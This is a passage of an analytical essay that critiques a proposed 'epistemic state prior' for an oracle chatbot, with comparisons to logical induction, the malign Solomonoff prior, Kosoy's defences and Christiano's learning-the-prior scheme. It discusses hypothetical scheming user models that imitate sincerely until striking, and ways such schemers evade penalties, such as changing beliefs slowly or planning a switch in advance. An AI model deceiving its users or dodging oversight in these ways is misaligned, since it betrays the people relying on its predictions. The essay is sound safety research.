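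The rules also require a probability for Full-Knowledge, and so a probability distribution over entire epistemic states, which the ESP itself is supposed to provide. Leake avoids outright circularity by measuring the information relative to the "axioms above", meaning the rules listed earlier. But those rules would then have to define a distribution by themselves, and they can't until someone decides how to combine them.

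### From beliefs to the chatbot

Leake replaces the old weight of a user model, the product of its priors over user0 and step, with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P_u(\text{history},\ \text{user0} \wedge \text{step}) \mid \text{axioms about } P_u\right]$$

The 𝔼 stands for an average over the epistemic states that the rules allow, in which more likely states get more weight. User0 and step are descriptions of a person, though Leake writes "user0 ∧ step" as if they were statements. The formula presumably means the probability the user gives to "user0 and step describe me correctly". The program now weights each model by how strongly the user would believe it.

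If the models are neural networks, nobody has an opinion about a particular setting of millions of parameters. The default rule pulls every statement about a particular model towards the same value, so it doesn't favor any model until the user has said something relevant. The formula also uses the user's current beliefs, formed after reading the chatbot's messages, so the chatbot could once again change its own target by influencing the user. Using the user's beliefs at the start, $P_u([\,], \ldots)$, where [ ] is the empty history, would avoid this.

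The user can help by making claims. A claim is a formal statement between special tags, and the program searches everything the user has typed for claims that give some statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It treats them as constraints on $P_u$. Claims can be about user0 and step, and even about what the user would do in the counterfactual loop. In Leake's example, the user says that if someone tells them in the loop to repeat something verbatim, they will. They then put it formally:

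$$\forall s,\quad P_u(\text{history},\ \text{counterfactual\_loop}(\text{"please repeat: "} + s) = s) = 0.9$$

For every string *s*, the user is 90% confident that the loop will return *s* when asked to repeat it. If only two models were left, one that repeats the string and one that doesn't, a coherent user who made this claim would give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

Leake's code has two problems in how it handles claims. It tests them alongside the check that a model fits the history, but whether $P_u$ satisfies a claim depends on the user's actual epistemic state, which the AI doesn't know. Averaging only over states that satisfy both the rules and the claims would make more sense. The code also applies every claim to the current history. If a user claimed 0.9 for a statement an hour ago and claims 0.4 now, no epistemic state satisfies both claims, so every model gets a weight of zero.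 Attaching each claim to the moment when the user made it, as Leake does in the example about the Moon, would let users change their minds.

A commenter on the post asked how bad it would be if the user made a fundamental but non-obvious mistake, and whether the prior would "instantly collapse". Leake's claim about repetition shows how easily a user could make such a mistake. It covers every string, including those that contain the phrase that ends the loop. The program deletes that phrase from the result, so for these strings the loop can never return *s*, and a careful user would give the statement a probability near zero. An exact constraint makes no allowance for such mistakes. The program could instead treat a claim as another soft pull, which would give the user's word a little less weight.

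### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, at MIRI, had already worked out a much more complete theory of reasoners who are unsure about logic. Their algorithm, a logical inductor, gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities as a slow process proves theorems. They compare each probability to the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. Roughly, they require only that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits.

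Logical inductors have many good properties. In the limit, their probabilities become fully coherent. This alone would be a weak guarantee because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner could be certain of two incompatible statements right up to the moment it calculated the answer. But a logical inductor also learns many patterns before it can prove them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it comes to give about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7" for large *n*, where Leake's default would start at 50%. MIRI's researchers had earlier achieved this ability to learn frequencies and a second desirable property only separately, as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* explains.

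Leake couldn't simply use a logical inductor as the ESP. It is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues, who invented it, call it "ultimately impractical". It also produces one sequence of probabilities, whereas the ESP needs a distribution over the many epistemic states a user might be in. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how a good reasoner's beliefs should improve, but the chatbot has to model one person's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Finally, the algorithm combines a list of trading strategies, each of which is a program, and Leake wants a prior that isn't built on programs.

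## Does modelling beliefs keep manipulative hypotheses out?

Leake argues that the ESP is benign in one sentence of *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*. The prior covers only what the user believes, so a demon that imitated the user "until it's time to strike" would have to appear in it as a set of beliefs. Leake expects that set to be much weirder, and almost certainly more complex, than the beliefs of a user who has been sincere all along. If the ESP gives little weight to weird and complex sets of beliefs, it gives little weight to demons. Most of the argument depends on the claim about weirdness, which Leake hedges with "hopefully".

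### Is scheming complicated?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses a similar argument about programs, which it calls "malign implies complex". A program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then makes false predictions seems to need everything an accurate program needs, plus an instruction to switch, and the extra bits would lower its weight. Xu replies that the switch adds nothing to the program's length, because the agents inside the program decide to switch on their own.

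This reply is somewhat weaker when we measure the complexity of beliefs. A program of a few bytes can generate a civilisation, but an epistemic state is a list of opinions, and an alien's opinions take about as much space to write down as anyone else's. So the ESP seems to block the simplest route for malign hypotheses, in which a very short program runs for a very long time and produces schemers without any extra code to describe them. This is a good reason to take Leake's idea seriously.

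But the ESP also favours coherence, and in a coherent mind, a belief that follows from other beliefs adds little to the total penalty. A schemer's plan follows from its goal and its view of its situation. The ESP would therefore penalise the goal and the view but hardly the plan, and a sincere user also has a goal and a view of the situation.

Leake's rules don't penalize a schemer's beliefs more than a sincere user's. The default is symmetrical around 1/2, so before the user makes any claims, being 95% sure of "I would hand power back" is as likely as being 95% sure of the opposite. Reversing that belief in a sincere user, along with whatever follows from it, produces a schemer with about the same weight. Schemers seem stranger to us than honest people because we know a lot about people, and the rules don't include that knowledge.

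Requiring beliefs to be coherent may even let programs back into the prior as hypotheses. Xu imagines a programming language in which every character must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to call a command that runs ordinary Python, which bypasses any safety features of the new language. Leake's formal language can describe programs, so it probably has a similar loophole. For example, a user might believe "this program gives the right answer to every question". If the user's beliefs are coherent, that one belief determines countless others with almost no added complexity, and the program could contain agents.

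Leake has a similar worry about inference rules, and asks whether an AI that has to weigh sets of consistent rules by their complexity is just weighing halting programs by their length "with extra steps". The two tasks are alike, because a set of inference rules is a procedure for producing statements, and there is no general method for determining whether such a set is consistent, just as there is none for determining whether a program halts. Designers could avoid the weighing by choosing one standard set of rules in advance. The AI would then be worse at modelling people with unusual ways of reasoning, which is probably acceptable. But fixing the rules wouldn't stop a user from believing in the program.

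### Patient schemers

A demon that strikes seems to change suddenly, so the stability rule looks like a natural defence. Suppose a belief moves by *d* in one second and the rule's standard deviation is σ. Compared with no movement at all, the rule charges

$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

With σ = 0.05, a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in one second carries a penalty of about 185 bits, which divides the hypothesis's weight by $2^{185}$. If the same fall is spread evenly over 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), the total penalty is only 0.18 bits, so a schemer that needed to change its mind could avoid nearly all of it by doing so slowly.

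It doesn't need to change its mind, though. It can believe from the start that it will cooperate until a certain moment and then stop. When that moment comes, its behaviour changes but its beliefs don't, so the rule adds no penalty. A sincere user who abandons a belief at once after surprising news still gets the full 185-bit penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on honesty.

The rule about the total size of the epistemic state doesn't help much either. Suppose the designers estimate that a person's beliefs contain a billion bits, with a standard deviation of 100 million. If keeping a secret makes a schemer's beliefs 1,000 bits larger than a sincere user's, the difference is 0.00001 standard deviations, and the rule penalises the schemer by less than a thousandth of a bit. Leake's alternative, which puts the peak of the curve at zero, would penalise extra beliefs more, but it would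 also favour minds with far fewer beliefs than any real person has.

### The user models are still programs

A bigger problem with the premise that the prior covers only beliefs is that the chatbot still gets its answers by running every user model through the counterfactual loop, not from epistemic states. The ESP only supplies the weights, so the models are as likely to contain demons as before.

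If the models are neural networks, those weights start out about equal, which favours behaviours that require fewer parameters to have particular values. Imagine a tiny network with 1,000 parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. If a behaviour requires particular values for 300 of them, the other 700 are free, so $2^{700}$ settings produce that behaviour. A behaviour that requires 310 particular values has only $2^{690}$ settings, so it gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Each extra bit that a behaviour requires halves its weight, just as in the Solomonoff prior. Equal weights would therefore bring back something like the implicit prior of neural networks, which the ESP is supposed to replace.

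Real networks seem to have a bias in this direction. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A narrow network isn't quite the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

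The format of the user models could affect whether manipulative hypotheses get in. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's remark that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same parameters in many places. Without it, every step of a computation needs its own parameters, so a network that simulated a civilisation would have to be enormous, with its parameters set very precisely. Leake could require the user models to be networks without weight sharing, but the program applies `step` every second with the same parameters, and the counterfactual loop has no time limit, so some sharing seems to be built into the design.

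Claims are the best hope of getting away from equal weights. In the original design, chat could not change the ratio between a malign model and an aligned one if both fitted the conversation, but a claim can. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that malign models hold 90% of the remaining weight and aligned ones 10%. The user now claims, with probability 0.95, that if the loop gave them power they would hand it back. If the user's beliefs are coherent and the formal statement separates the two kinds of model, the aligned models end up with 95% of the weight. The user has supplied evidence about a situation that will never occur, which ordinary observation can't supply. This is probably a better argument for the ESP than the weirdness of demons.

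But the claim has to affect the weights of individual models. To lower the weight of one network, the ESP must attribute to the user some grasp of the fact that *this* network would keep the power, which is a fact about a computation. A year-long loop at one step per second would take more than 31 million steps, and no human could follow even one of them. If the rules make the user coherent enough to know such facts, the user is close to logically omniscient, and the prior hardly penalises any of the consequences of believing in a program. If they leave the user less coherent, the claim doesn't affect the models and their weights stay about equal. There may be a useful level of coherence in between, but Leake gives no reason to expect one.

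### Mistaken users

The commenter who asked whether the prior would collapse if the user made a basic mistake also suggested that the user might make only claims that have little to do with the facts that matter. Leake doesn't seem to have answered either point. In the second case, the prior wouldn't collapse. It would keep giving the user models roughly equal weights, along with the bias towards simple behaviour.

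Contradictory claims may do less damage than the commenter feared if the rules of coherence are soft. Suppose a user claims 0.99 for A, 0.99 for "if A then B", and 0.01 for B. A coherent person who accepted the first two claims would give B at least 0.98, so under exact rules no epistemic state would satisfy all three. With soft rules, the ESP would put "A and B" at about 0.5, halfway between the 0.98 that the first two claims imply and the 0.01 that the third allows. Every epistemic state that satisfies the claims has to break the rules somewhere, so the AI can still compare those states with one another.

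False beliefs about the world are not a problem in themselves, since the ESP is supposed to include the user's errors. If the user thinks the Moon is larger than the Earth, the AI should record that belief. Users' false beliefs about themselves are more dangerous, because the chatbot uses what users believe about themselves to choose between user models. Someone who is wrongly 95% sure that they would give up power will steer the chatbot towards models of a better person than they are. That mistake might be welcome, but people can be just as wrong about their patience or judgement.

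### Corrupting the teacher

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation close to Leake's. A predictor has to guess what a person will say after thinking in a sealed room for a year. Aliens who want to influence the guess could create many copies of the situation, either in simulations or on real planets kept as "zoos", and control what the person says in each. A predictor that knew it might be in any of these copies would expect the person to say what the aliens chose.

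In a 2017 comment on that post, Kosoy pointed out that an AI with the right goals could resist manipulation. It would act as if it were on the original Earth, because its choices would matter far more there. But if it learns its goals by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt those goals. Kosoy concluded that this kind of solution only moves the problem "to a different place". Leake's chatbot has the same problem, since its goal is to print whatever it predicts the user would say after reflecting.

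Kosoy suggested a defence in two stages. Designers would first make the correct hypothesis roughly as probable as the malicious ones, for example by giving hypotheses a short way to refer to the AI's own source code, so that "look for the place where this code is running" would be a short description. The AI would then have to act sensibly while both kinds of hypothesis remained plausible. Kosoy's idea was to give little importance to times when the hypotheses make different predictions about the teacher. Their predictions can't differ constantly, because the malicious hypotheses become less probable whenever the AI observes the teacher at one of those times.

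The ESP is an attempt at the first stage. The second wouldn't work for the counterfactual loop, because nobody ever observes its result.

In a later review beneath *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the attack doesn't depend on the peculiarities of Solomonoff's theory. An AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, if its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and outputs (which Kosoy calls "cartesianism"), and if it can reason well enough to work out what civilisations in other simple universes would want. Cartesianism matters because a cartesian hypothesis must specify which part of its world supplies the AI's data, and simulators can keep that description short.

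Leake's chatbot almost exactly meets the condition about inputs and outputs, since a user model is a rule for turning the chatbot's messages into the user's typing. The oracle presumably reasons well enough. The remaining condition is a preference for simple explanations. The ESP was meant to weaken this preference, but equal weights on network parameters would restore it. Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to get rid of cartesianism, which the ESP doesn't try to do.

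A reader of the review objected that such failures are weird by the standards of human reasoning. The reader was confident that no argument about simulators could make them stab their family, and found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument. Kosoy answered that people do counterintuitive things because they believe in heaven and hell. Even so, the objection helps explain the appeal of Leake's idea. If the ESP worked, the chatbot would give "aliens are simulating this conversation" only as much weight as its user does, which for most users is very little.

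### Human judgement or a better-informed machine

Earlier, in 2020, Christiano proposed a more direct way to replace a machine's prior with human judgement. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that ordinary training relies on whatever prior is built into a neural network, which Christiano thinks is the wrong one because it "fails to really capture our beliefs". An AI with that prior may learn to give answers that look good to its overseers, or may predict well only while this serves some other goal.

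Suppose we have a set of labelled photographs of dogs and want to label a new set that looks quite different. Christiano's method searches for a text *Z* containing the lessons of the first set, such as descriptions of each breed. People estimate how likely *Z* is to be true before they look at the photographs. They also estimate how likely each label *y* is for its photograph *x* if *Z* is true. The AI looks for the *Z* that maximises

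$$\log P(Z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

People then use that text to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network trained to imitate them labels the rest. Generalizing from the old set to the new one is the risky step, and people do it. The network only has to generalize from the sample to other photographs in the new set.

Christiano asks people for their probabilities, whereas Leake tries to infer them from general rules and a few claims. Leake's approach takes far less human work, but someone has to write rules that describe human belief well enough.

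The main criticism of Christiano's method is that *Z* may get too big for anyone to judge. To compete with ordinary AI, it might have to be as long as a library, or resemble the weights of a neural network. Even 1,000 independent statements, each 99% certain, have only a 0.004% chance of all being true. If the statements aren't independent, people have to judge how they are related, which they can do for only a few at a time.

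*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the probabilities of single statements and pairs don't determine the probability that all the statements are true. Consider the statements "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each has probability 1/2, any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4. If "1 or 4" is replaced with "2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can no longer be true at once. The ESP faces the same difficulty because "this network describes me" amounts to a claim about millions of parameters together. A user who makes claims about a few things at a time may barely constrain its probability.

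The network in Christiano's scheme might also have goals of its own and imitate people only while that is useful. Leake avoids this risk by assuming a perfectly obedient oracle. Beth Barnes, who has worked on Christiano's idea, said in an interview that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. Nobody appears to have formalised or tested the ESP since Leake proposed it.

Ebtekar and colleagues take the opposite approach. They keep the prior over programs but give the programs more information. A program may look things up in everything the reasoner has access to, which they call the reasoner's "information vantage point". The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a program with web access can fetch it with one short command. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, a rival predictor can outperform theirs only to the extent that it contains information about the data that the vantage point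 lacks. If no realistic predictor can do much better, the case for the ESP has to rest on safety rather than accuracy. They also see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this kind of prediction, which would make Leake's concern about such priors more practical than it looks.

A richer vantage point might help against malign hypotheses. If it included the user's letters, the laws of physics and the AI's own code, a benign description of the user would get shorter, much as in Kosoy's first stage. But programs containing scheming agents could use the same information. The theorem also limits only the total error, like the older guarantee for the Solomonoff prior, and it doesn't cover the counterfactual loop, because the AI never receives the loop's result as data.
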